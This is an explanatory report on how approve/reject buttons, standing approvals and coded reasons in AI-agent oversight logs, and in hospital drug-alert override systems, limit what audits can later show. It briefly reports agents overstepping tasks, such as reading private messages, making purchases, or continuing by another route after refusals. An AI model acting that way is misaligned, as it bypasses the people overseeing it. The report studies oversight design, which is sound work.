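# How the design of approval categories shapes what oversight records can later reveal

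## What does a record of human oversight contain?

In practice, human oversight of an AI system means that a person reviews something the system has produced or proposed and decides whether it goes ahead. Doctors do this with computer-drafted messages to patients, moderators with posts that software has flagged, and programmers with code. The volumes can be large. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it.

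An oversight record is whatever the software stores about one person's review of one machine output. It may be a single word or several pages. People come back to it months later with questions the reviewer never considered, and by then the reviewer may well have forgotten the case. How much they can find out depends largely on what a designer decided before the first review, above all which answers a reviewer could give.

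### One review and the traces it can leave

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can run tools as well as write text, manages an online shop's database. On 5 December it proposes a command to delete all shopping carts that customers abandoned more than 90 days ago. The software pauses the agent and shows the request to an employee, the reviewer. She reads it and clicks approve, and the agent deletes the carts.

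The shop could keep any of these facts about her click:

- the proposal, meaning the exact command with its dates and table names
- what the screen showed her, which may have been the full command or only a one-line summary of it
- her decision
- her reason
- how confident she was
- who she was
- how long she took
- what happened afterwards, for example whether a customer complained or someone had to restore the carts from a backup

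The action an agent proposed and what the reviewer saw on screen are easy to confuse. If the reviewer saw only the summary "clean up old carts" and the command contained a wrong date, an auditor who has only the command will blame her for missing an error she was never shown. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that a review request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history of the run. For the log kept afterwards, it recommends only the reviewer's identity, the rationale and the time. A team could follow that logging advice exactly and still have no record of what the reviewer saw.

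Nobody knows the later outcome when the reviewer clicks, so someone has to link it to the record afterwards, which requires an identifier common to both. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement that ties an agent's working sessions to the code change they produced, so that an investigator can trace the change back to those sessions. Their format has a mandatory field for the accountable owner and an optional one for human reviewers. Their worked example names the same person in both.

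Her judgement itself sits in the decision, the reason and the confidence. Designers have six main ways to collect it. Suppose the reviewer had noticed that the command used 1 September as its cut-off, when 90 days back from 5 December is 6 September:

| Form of record | What the reviewer does | What the shop's log might then hold |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Picks one of two decision categories (fixed outcomes) | "rejected" |
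| Edit | Corrects the command and lets the new version run | Both commands, one with each date |
| Escalate or defer | Passes the request to another person, or puts it off | "sent to database administrator" |
| Coded reason | Picks an explanation from a fixed menu | "wrong date range" |
| Free-text reason | Types an explanation | "90 days back is 6 Sept, not 1 Sept" |
| Confidence rating | States how sure she is | "80%" |

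A system can combine them, for instance a rejection with a coded reason and a rating.

### What current agent frameworks offer

Developers usually build agents with ready-made libraries, called frameworks, and many of these can pause for human input. The documentation of five current products describes only some of the items in the table. All five let a reviewer approve or reject, some allow editing, and free text is mostly optional. None lists a menu of reasons or a confidence rating as something a reviewer can supply.

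LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes the widest set of options for a reviewer, who can approve a tool call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or "respond", which is for tools that exist to ask a person something. The developer decides which of the four each tool allows. In one of the page's examples, the tool that runs database commands allows only approve and reject. Under that configuration, the shop's reviewer could not have fixed the date herself.

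LangChain's software also records decisions unevenly. After a rejection, it adds a message to the agent's history, marked with the decision. The output of a call that a reviewer approved or edited has no such mark, and neither does the output of a call that a rule allowed without review. (In one of its two modes, the software does by default add a note that a reviewer replaced the call.) The developer's rule for when to ask a person runs again after the reviewer answers. If the result is now that no review is needed, the tool runs and the software ignores the answer, even a rejection. A company that logged its reviewers' clicks separately would then have a record of a rejection for an action that went ahead.

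In Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs, reviewers request changes to an agent's output instead of editing it themselves. According to Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators*, the reviewer can approve the output, reject it or request changes in writing, in which case the agent produces a new version. The software keeps every version and all feedback, so a later reader can follow how the output changed. It also has separate statuses for reviews that ran out of time and reviews that ran out of permitted rounds, so a missing response isn't recorded as a rejection. The documented format for each human response includes the action taken, the feedback and the round number, but has no field for the reviewer's identity.

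GDP Labs' *HITL Audit Log* recommends four decision values: approved, rejected, skipped, and skipped because time ran out. It also recommends recording a snapshot of the tool's arguments and the times when the request appeared and when someone resolved it. A long gap between those times is weak evidence of careful review, since the reviewer may have been away, but a gap of one second suggests the reviewer barely looked at the request.

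Sample code also matters because developers copy it. The audit table in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* accepts only "approved" or "rejected" as a decision, requires a name and a time, and leaves the reason optional. If a reviewer approves without giving a reason, the sample code passes "Approved" to the waiting workflow as the reason. The sample reject button sends "Declined" as the reason, and the approve button sends "admin" as the reviewer's name. If a developer kept these placeholders, the name and reason fields would be filled in but hold no information beyond the decision.

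In the coding agent Codex, the final record of a command can leave out how a person approved it. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes five ways a person can answer a proposed command: accept it, accept it for the rest of the session, accept it and add a rule for similar commands, decline, or cancel. The second and third are standing approvals, in which one human decision lets many future actions run without further review. But the command's final status is only completed, failed or declined. A reader can't tell from that status alone whether a person read and accepted the command or it ran under a permission given earlier.

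Rao (2026), in *How Agent Frameworks Solve Human-in-the-Loop*, compared six frameworks and found similar limits. The approval mechanisms in OpenAI's Agents SDK and Pydantic AI let a person approve or refuse an action but not change it. CrewAI's review comes after the agent has run its tools, so approval there means accepting a result, and a refusal cannot prevent the tool calls. In Agno, a developer can set an unanswered request to count as approved, so "approved" in the record may mean that nobody responded.

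### Many states of mind, one label

Even when a person did click, "approved" can mean many different things. Suppose five employees each review a request like the one about the carts, and all five approve it.

One reviewer checks the command, counts the rows it would delete and agrees with it. Another clicks without reading. A third worries that some of the carts belong to customers with an open complaint, but assumes the agent must have checked. The fourth would like the deletion to run at night, when the shop is quiet, but has no button for that. The fifth notices that the cut-off date is five days out, but decides this is harmless because the next clean-up will catch the leftovers.

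Apart from names and times, the log now holds five identical rows.

The central difficulty with decision categories is that reviews can differ in ways someone might later want to know about, including what the reviewer thought, and still leave the same record. Any procedure that starts from the record must then return the same answer for all of them. A record can therefore settle a question only if the answer is the same for every review that would have left that record. It can settle whether someone clicked "approve", but not whether she read what she was approving.

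In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) states that a record can answer a yes-or-no legal question only if some procedure can recover the true answer from the record's content. For example, whether a human was able to intervene depends on whether somebody had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it. A log of which permitted actions ran and when contains neither fact, and protecting the log against tampering does not add them. Janssen has designed an experiment in which expert panels try to answer such questions from records containing less and more information, but the July 2026 version reports no results. The logical point does not depend on those results, but how often the logs companies actually keep fall short remains an open question.

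The test applies to the whole record, so other fields can distinguish cases that share a label. Reading time would identify many of the reviewers who approve without looking. With an edit button, the reviewer who wanted a night-time run could have recorded that by changing the command. The reviewer who had doubts is harder to identify, because her doubt leaves no trace unless the system asks for a reason or a confidence rating and she answers honestly. More categories help only to the extent that reviewers choose the right one, and those who did not read a request will not choose a category that says so. Finding them requires measuring reading time or inserting a request that any attentive person would refuse.

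Records also group together rejections made for different reasons. The command may have been wrong, it may have been right but badly timed, or the reviewer may not have understood it and refused it to be safe.

### Three later uses

How much any of this matters depends on what the record is for, and people mainly return to oversight records for three purposes.

The oldest use of these records is audit, in which someone other than the reviewer examines a past decision to establish whether it was sound and who is responsible for it. If the deleted carts become relevant to a dispute with a customer, the auditor can see from the five identical rows who approved each deletion and when. The auditor can't see whether the reviewer checked anything before approving, which is probably what the dispute will depend on.

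Developers may also want to use the decisions to train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score outputs. Those scores then steer the training of another model. If the five approvals were used as training data, all five would count equally as positive examples, including one for a command with a wrong date and one from a person who read nothing. An auditor can ask reviewers about their decisions, but a training run uses only the recorded labels.

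The third purpose is to notice reviewer drift, a change over time in a reviewer's attention, accuracy or standard that the cases themselves do not explain. Suppose the employee who counts rows in January is clicking without reading by June. If the agent's proposals are mostly good, her column reads "approved" throughout, and the change only becomes visible when a bad proposal gets through. Finding drift requires comparing decisions from month to month, which is harder if the company redesigns its buttons in March.

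### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to regulate both logging and human oversight of AI, but it requires less detail about the reviewer than one might expect. These requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those tied to the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that tidies a shop's database would not normally count as high-risk.

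*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, or to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. The article does not mention a reviewer's reasons or confidence. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

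Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These requirements concern what a person can do while the system runs, and Kainan and Hershman stress that keeping a log is a different duty. Janssen adds that a log can satisfy the letter of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence that oversight was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further and argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not meet Article 12 at all where people and AI work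 together. Its proposed format would also record points of oversight and who owned the final decision. The paper's argument is an interpretation of Article 12, whose wording does not spell this out.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then mostly come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. From the start dates, organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A technical standard may eventually add detail on logging. A draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment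 until 20 August 2026, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

A log that otherwise works well can still fail to identify the reviewer. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes an early attempt at one company, where a team spent about 32 person-hours installing a logging tool, partly to debug its product and partly to prepare for Article 12. The team could then trace individual calls to the language model, but the tool recorded use by customer organisation, so the log did not show who had overseen a result. Recording that person would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy.

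## What can a log of approvals and rejections show?

The simplest oversight record marks each request as "approved" or "rejected", and coding agents generate many of these records. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent outlines a piece of work before starting it.

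Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to justify replacing the prompts. New sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions now start by default in "auto mode", where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) decides instead of the user. The company argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish this, though it may well be true.

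### What a 3% rejection rate leaves open

How often a reviewer rejects depends on three things: the share of proposals that are harmful (π), her catch rate (h, the share of harmful proposals she rejects) and her false-alarm rate (f, the share of harmless proposals she rejects). Her overall rejection rate r is then

r = πh + (1 − π)f

The log gives r and none of the other three, and very different combinations produce the same r. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 proposals:

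| | Attentive team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are harmful (π) | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Catch rate (h) | 1 | 0.15 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0 | 0 |
| Rejections in the log | 30 | 30 |
| Harmful proposals approved | 0 | 170 |

Both logs contain 970 approvals and 30 rejections. A third team that rejected 3% of requests at random would produce the same totals, no matter how many of the requests were harmful.

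The equation also makes changes in the approval rate hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. If the two figures count the same kind of prompt, the rejection rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

A reviewer with a very high approval rate can still be a good reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. It approves around 99% of the requests that reach it, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, but it denied 90.3% of synthetic test cases involving unintended data transfers, weakened security or irreversible operations.

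Reviewers can also reject many actions and still miss much of the harm. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Counting overreach as harm, π is 7/18, h is 0.596 and f is 0.059, so r is about 27%. That is nine times the rejection rate in Claude Code, yet these reviewers approved about two in five of the actions they should have stopped.

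Someone who knows π from another source can sometimes use the log to put an upper limit on h. The harmful proposals a reviewer rejected can't outnumber all her rejections, so h is at most r/π. If an independent check found that 10% of proposals were harmful, reviewers who rejected 3% of proposals caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. If the check found 2%, the log would put no limit on h.

Measuring h directly requires cases with a known answer, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The company also used a model to grade the outcomes of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some harm does get past manual approval, but a sample of flagged sessions can't be used to estimate π or h for ordinary ones.

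The same caution applies to the 39% rejection rate for plans. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a safe one because she wants a different approach. Still, users could hardly reject 39% of plans by reflex and get any work done, so most of those rejections probably come from people who read the plan.

### What people do behind the same click

Surveys suggest that reviewers within real groups differ in how carefully they read requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share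 of careful readers is probably lower. A single approval rate for a whole company averages over all these habits.

Users also express much of their disagreement outside the approve and reject buttons. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in about 46% they objected in writing afterwards, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A log of permission clicks would miss those objections. The developers also kept 65.0% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that this difference could mean better code or less scrutiny, and approvals in a log are ambiguous in the same way.

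A rejection can be unclear as well. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Each refusal might have meant "don't run this command" or "don't attempt this at all", and the button offered no way to specify which. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software around agents, warns that telling an agent only "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. It recommends also telling the agent who or what refused, such as a person, a rule or a safety check. Recording this in the log would let an auditor separate human refusals from automatic ones.

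### How much information a click can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on what these logs can hold. Entropy is the average surprise of an outcome, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. For a reviewer who rejects a share r of requests, it is

H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

At the 3% rejection rate for permission clicks, each rejection carries about 5.1 bits of information because it is rare, and each approval carries about 0.04. The average is about 0.19 bits per decision. At the 39% rejection rate for plans, the average is about 0.96 bits, close to the maximum of 1. A thousand permission clicks therefore carry at most about 194 bits, and a thousand decisions on plans carry at most about five times as many.

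These figures are upper limits on what the clicks could reveal about anything. Someone who rejected plans by tossing a weighted coin could also produce 0.96 bits per decision, but a reader would learn nothing about the plans.

How much of the information concerns harm depends on the reviewer. The attentive team's clicks show exactly which proposals were harmful, so all 0.19 bits are about harm. For the inattentive team, the figure is about 0.07 bits, roughly a tenth of what a reader would need to sort that team's proposals into harmful and harmless. An auditor can calculate the maximum from the log, but needs π, h and f to calculate how much of the information is about harm.

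### Standing approvals

So far each click has concerned one action. A standing approval covers many, including some that the agent has not yet thought of proposing.

When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can answer yes, no, or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". According to Anthropic's documentation, the last option saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in the same code repository. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers variants the user has never seen. Choosing this option for several commands chained together can save up to five rules with one click.

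Suppose the agent then runs tests 400 times over two months. The record contains 400 actions but only one judgement by the user. She may have decided that running tests is always safe, or she may only have wanted to fix that afternoon's bug without interruptions, and the saved rule would be the same in either case. She also couldn't explain her choice in the prompt, because Claude Code lets users attach a comment to a single yes or no but not to an answer that saves a rule, even though the saved rule has a wider effect.

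Such rules are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. About 62% of users had bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off, so the 97% includes no clicks from those sessions.

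Many of the rules are also extremely broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

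Even the exact text of an approved command may not reveal what the person authorised. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. These cases show that a user can allow an action without knowing about it. They can't be used to estimate the risk of standing approvals, because sessions that went well don't generate reports.

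The evidence is against treating even a standing approval as the user's considered policy. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 study participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. People seem far more reluctant to allow actions when they write rules in advance, with no prompt interrupting them. Yan asked 35 participants to set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. The two studies differ in participants and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that many standing approvals reflect impatience. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

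Software can make this mistake too. Anthropic tested its auto-mode classifier on 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance because they had approved something similar earlier.

Standing approvals also distort the approval rate. Suppose a user rejects 30 of 1,000 requests, then writes a rule covering 500 routine commands she would have approved anyway. Her rejection rate doubles from 3% to 6%, although she is no more careful than before. If the rule also covers commands she would have rejected, those disappear from the count too, and the rate could move in either direction.

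Narrower approval rules preserve more of the user's original judgement. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* distinguishes rules for one exact command, for all commands that begin the same way, and for a whole tool. It advises storing these rules where the agent can't write, so that the agent can't grant itself permissions. With an exact-command rule, a later reader knows that the user saw the text of the command that ran, although a script it calls may have changed since the approval.

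### What the simple log does well

Reviewers can approve or reject an action quickly. Yan's participants who judged all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds on them, about eight seconds each, and typing a reason every time would have taken much longer. As long as the agent waits for an answer, the data has no gaps. Nobody has to interpret the two values, so a company can count them across reviewers and months.

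A log of approvals and rejections is most useful for assigning responsibility. Combined with the exact command and the reviewer's name, it shows who authorised what, and which actions ran without authorisation. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners asked for persistent information or audit logs.

To show how often a person reviewed an action, a log must record one-off and standing approvals separately. Claude Code's monitoring data has a field for the source of each decision, which Anthropic's documentation lists alongside the decision itself ("accept" or "reject"). The field distinguishes between permanent user approvals, temporary user approvals, and decisions made by configuration. With it, an auditor could avoid counting 400 test runs under one standing approval as 400 acts of review.

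Time stamps help to find reviewers who barely looked, but only if the log also records what they saw. Claude Code can record how long it waited for each permission decision, though this tracing is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Even when tracing is on, it leaves out the text of the command unless someone enables a further setting. Without the text, an auditor might see an approval after two seconds and not know whether the user had three words to read or 200 lines.

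A longer wait doesn't guarantee a good decision either, since Yan's participants took eight seconds per action and still approved 40% of the overreach. Time stamps are more reliable for establishing the order of events. They show whether a decision came before the action it was meant to authorise. If the log also records when each rule was saved, they show which click first allowed a command that ran months later.

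## Do coded reasons tell the truth about why a reviewer decided?

A log of approvals and rejections doesn't record the reviewer's reasons. The easiest way to add them is a menu of coded reasons. None of the agent products described earlier documents such a menu, so the best evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors have chosen from similar menus millions of times.

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software checks the order against the patient's records. If it finds a problem, such as an allergy or a bad interaction with another medicine, it interrupts her with an alert. She can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by going ahead anyway. Many hospitals ask her for a reason when she overrides an alert.

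*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that doctors override about 80% of drug-interaction alerts. Overriding is often the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

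An AI agent proposes actions that a person can reject, while a drug alert warns against an order that a doctor has proposed. Overriding the alert means disagreeing with the machine, so an override resembles a rejected command more than an approved one. But overrides are far more common than rejections. A doctor who overrides 80% of her alerts has to give 80 reasons per 100 alerts, while a Claude Code user who rejects 3% of permission prompts would have to give three per 100 prompts. The hospital results may therefore be too pessimistic for a menu that appears only after a rejection, but they are a fair warning for one that also appears after every approval.

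In both settings, asking for a reason only when someone disagrees with the machine makes agreeing quicker, which is partly what some hospitals intend. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list four common purposes of override reasons: to document that the doctor knew of the risk, in case of a malpractice claim; to inform colleagues such as the pharmacist; to make doctors think twice; and to find out which alerts need fixing. A code picked at random might still slow a doctor down, but the other three purposes require the code to be true.

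### A menu without medical reasons

The largest of these studies comes from two hospitals in Riyadh. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4,231,743 overrides from June 2015 to December 2017, which was 95.2% of all the alerts in that period. The software required a choice from a menu after each override:

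| Menu entry | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Physician Approved Override | 43.4% |
| No Overridden Reason Selected | 37.7% |
| Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction | 7.8% |
| Physician Clinical Judgement | 5.5% |
| Physician Addressed | 3.0% |
| Everything else, including free text | 2.7% |

The top two entries account for 81% of overrides, but they record only that somebody overrode an alert, which the log already showed. Most of the other entries add who looked at the matter. None of the eleven gives a medical reason, such as the patient having taken the drug safely before, so even a conscientious doctor could not have chosen one from the menu.

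These answers average about 1.9 bits of entropy per override, ten times as much as a permission click in Claude Code. But more than half of that entropy comes from the top two entries, and a reader learns nothing about the patient from knowing which of the two a doctor chose.

After the menu, the software invited doctors to type an explanation. They did so for under 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

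"Physician Approved Override" can describe a sound decision or a dangerous one, so two clinical pharmacists had to check the patients' records to find out whether the overrides were appropriate. They judged 79% of 307 overrides appropriate, but only 16 of the 37 for alerts about a newly recorded allergy. The 79% is not an estimate for the hospitals as a whole, because the sample included similar numbers of most alert types even though one type made up 80% of all alerts.

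More specific wording does not solve this if doctors don't read it. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied allergy alerts at a university hospital in Alabama, where clinicians overrode 98.9% of them in 2023. The most common reason, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

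In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug. That may well be why many of the doctors went ahead, but it is not among the nine reasons the study lists. The hospital was also one of the ten sites Wright and colleagues had studied, and their lists from 2016 already contain the same "Interaction noted" wording, so the menu has probably changed little since.

Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee that people will give one. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, examined 291,890 overrides at six medical centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. For "critical" interactions, doctors had to type a reason into a box, but the researchers classified 53% of the responses as "no reason provided". This may be because the software accepted a press of the space bar or enter key as an answer. When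 doctors wrote something, pharmacists found only about 43% of it useful for checking the prescription.

Grizzle and colleagues suggested that drop-down menus might improve communication. The Riyadh hospitals had such a menu, but more than a third of the answers were "No Overridden Reason Selected".

### "Will monitor as recommended"

Some of the most common codes describe what the doctor will do next. In the ten-site study, "will monitor" and similar codes made up about 40% of all stated reasons. Such a code can't be true or false when the doctor selects it, and the record of her selection will never show whether she later did what the code describes.

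Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked what happened after doctors overrode drug interaction warnings at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. To override a software warning about an interaction likely to cause serious injury, a doctor had to choose one of five reasons. She could promise to monitor the patient or change the dose, state that the patient had already taken both drugs together without trouble or that no other drug would do, or choose "Other".

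The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, 496 in total. They set aside 158 as inappropriate because the drug combination itself was too risky. For the other 338, a pharmacist searched the patient's record for evidence that the clinician had done what the code described. Monitoring counted as done if the clinician had ordered the right test in time, for instance within three weeks for a blood-clotting test.

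Of 121 overrides coded "will monitor", only 43 (35.5%) led to monitoring. Clinicians who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases (60%). The most reliable code was about the past. In 63 of the 78 cases (80.8%) where the clinician wrote that the patient already tolerated the combination, the patient had been on both drugs long enough to support this.

These figures cover doctors who override often, so they may be worse than average. They also can't show whether anyone lied, because a doctor who meant to order the test and forgot leaves the same record as one who never intended to. The patient goes without the test either way. An auditor should read "will monitor" as a statement of intent and check the record for the test.

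Clinicians chose "Other", the least informative code, without any explanation 80 times, and in 70 of those cases the pharmacist found a potential reason in the patient's notes. Having a potential reason in the notes is an easier standard to meet than completing a test on time, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, an auditor who trusted the overrides with a reassuring code and investigated only the unexplained ones would have focused on the wrong overrides.

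The same problem would arise if the online shop's reviewer could approve a deletion with the code "will check the backup first". To make use of that code, the shop would need to record the backup check and link it to the approval.

### Reasons that answer a different question

A menu can also contain options that are irrelevant to the decision. Wright and colleagues collected a year of drug-interaction alerts from ten US sites, where doctors had overridden 2.8 million alerts and given a coded reason for 2.0 million of them. The sites offered between 3 and 100 reasons each, 177 in total. About half of these (89) had nothing to do with drug interactions, including "Patient is NOT Pregnant" and "Barrett's Esophagus".

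Doctors chose these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times. The reasons were available because many sites used one list for every kind of alert, including allergy, pregnancy and dose alerts. Some sites reported that their software did not allow separate lists, while others had never set them up.

About 4% of stated reasons are wrong in a way that anyone can recognise without opening a patient's file. That figure is best treated as a minimum for careless answers, because a doctor who clicks at random will often pick a code that fits. Suppose a tenth of a menu's entries are irrelevant and 4% of the answers fall on them. If careless doctors picked evenly from the whole list and careful doctors never picked an irrelevant entry, 40% of all answers would be careless. In reality, careless clicks probably cluster on the top entry, so nobody can calculate the true share this way.

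Other codes pass the problem to someone else, such as "Defer to pharmacist", though the software does not necessarily pass the message on.

### What doctors mean by "inaccurate"

Hospitals would most like to use reason codes to find bad alerts. If doctors mark the useless ones, the hospital can switch them off and reduce interruptions. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) tested this in the intensive care units of a large US hospital. Clinicians there could override an alert without explanation or choose from up to six reasons, including "Inaccurate warning".

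They chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides, or 1.0%. The researchers reviewed the 93 that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions:

| Type of alert | Overrides reviewed | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 30 | 21 |
| Allergy | 48 | 40 |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 61 |

The zero for drug interactions partly reflects a strict standard. The researchers considered an override unjustified if the interaction put the patient at any risk of the harm in question, however rare. Most of the 15 cases involved a heart rhythm disturbance, and intensive care units monitor patients' hearts closely, so doctors who chose "inaccurate" may have meant that the warning was correct in general but not worth acting on in that unit. The researchers took the word to mean factually wrong. Clinicians who picked a code couldn't add a comment, which made it harder to tell what they meant.

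Fifteen cases are also very few. Even if 18% of such overrides were justified, a sample of 15 would contain no justified ones about one time in twenty. It is safer to conclude that "Inaccurate warning" identified faulty allergy alerts much more reliably than faulty interaction alerts.

Clinicians also left the code off most of the alerts it might have fit. Rehr and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about eight in nine interaction alerts are unhelpful, but clinicians applied the code to only 0.4% of the interaction alerts in these units. Counting the alerts coded "Inaccurate warning" would therefore greatly underestimate the number of bad alerts, and some of the alerts counted would be good ones.

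### The case for codes

Codes still have advantages over typed explanations. A computer can count two million of them in seconds, and they are easier to share. Wright and colleagues did not collect typed reasons at all, because earlier work had found patient information and sometimes passwords in them. Several of the ten sites would take part only if they could send anonymous totals. A company that wants to pool its oversight records with others would probably meet the same objections.

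Comparing the totals requires care because the kind of reason chosen most often, a promise to monitor, was available at only half of the ten sites. If doctors at one hospital promise to monitor and doctors at another don't, the second hospital's menu may just lack that option.

Codes are most informative when choosing them takes extra effort. Only 22 of the 493 clinicians in the intensive care study ever used "Inaccurate warning", and the one who used it most chose it for only 39% of their overrides. Rehr and colleagues infer from this that people chose it deliberately, and the 40 justified allergy overrides support this inference. In 30 of those, the patient had previously tolerated the drug. Five others came from faulty matching, such as when an allergy entry included the salt water used to dilute one drug and triggered an alert for another drug in salt water.

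These are specific, fixable faults, and a hospital could find them by reading 48 cases instead of thousands. A rarely used code works best for picking out cases to review, with a person checking each one before anyone switches off an alert.

### Which changes to a menu help?

In two small experiments, better menus produced better-looking answers. In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 20 prescribers work through simulated orders with an old design, in which they typed their reasons, and a new one with a menu. The median prescriber gave three more clinically appropriate reasons with the new design. But the new design also changed the timing and navigation of the alerts, so the menu may not explain the whole gain. Three prescribers misread the new screen and thought they couldn't override the alert.

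*Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts* (Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2015) tested lists of reasons tailored to the type of alert. In a randomised trial with 22 clinicians and 1,829 alerts, each clinician used both a tailored and a general list. Clinicians gave more reasons that suited the alert when they used the tailored list, and Rehr and colleagues put the improvement at about 12%. The tailored list did not reduce the number of nonsense answers.

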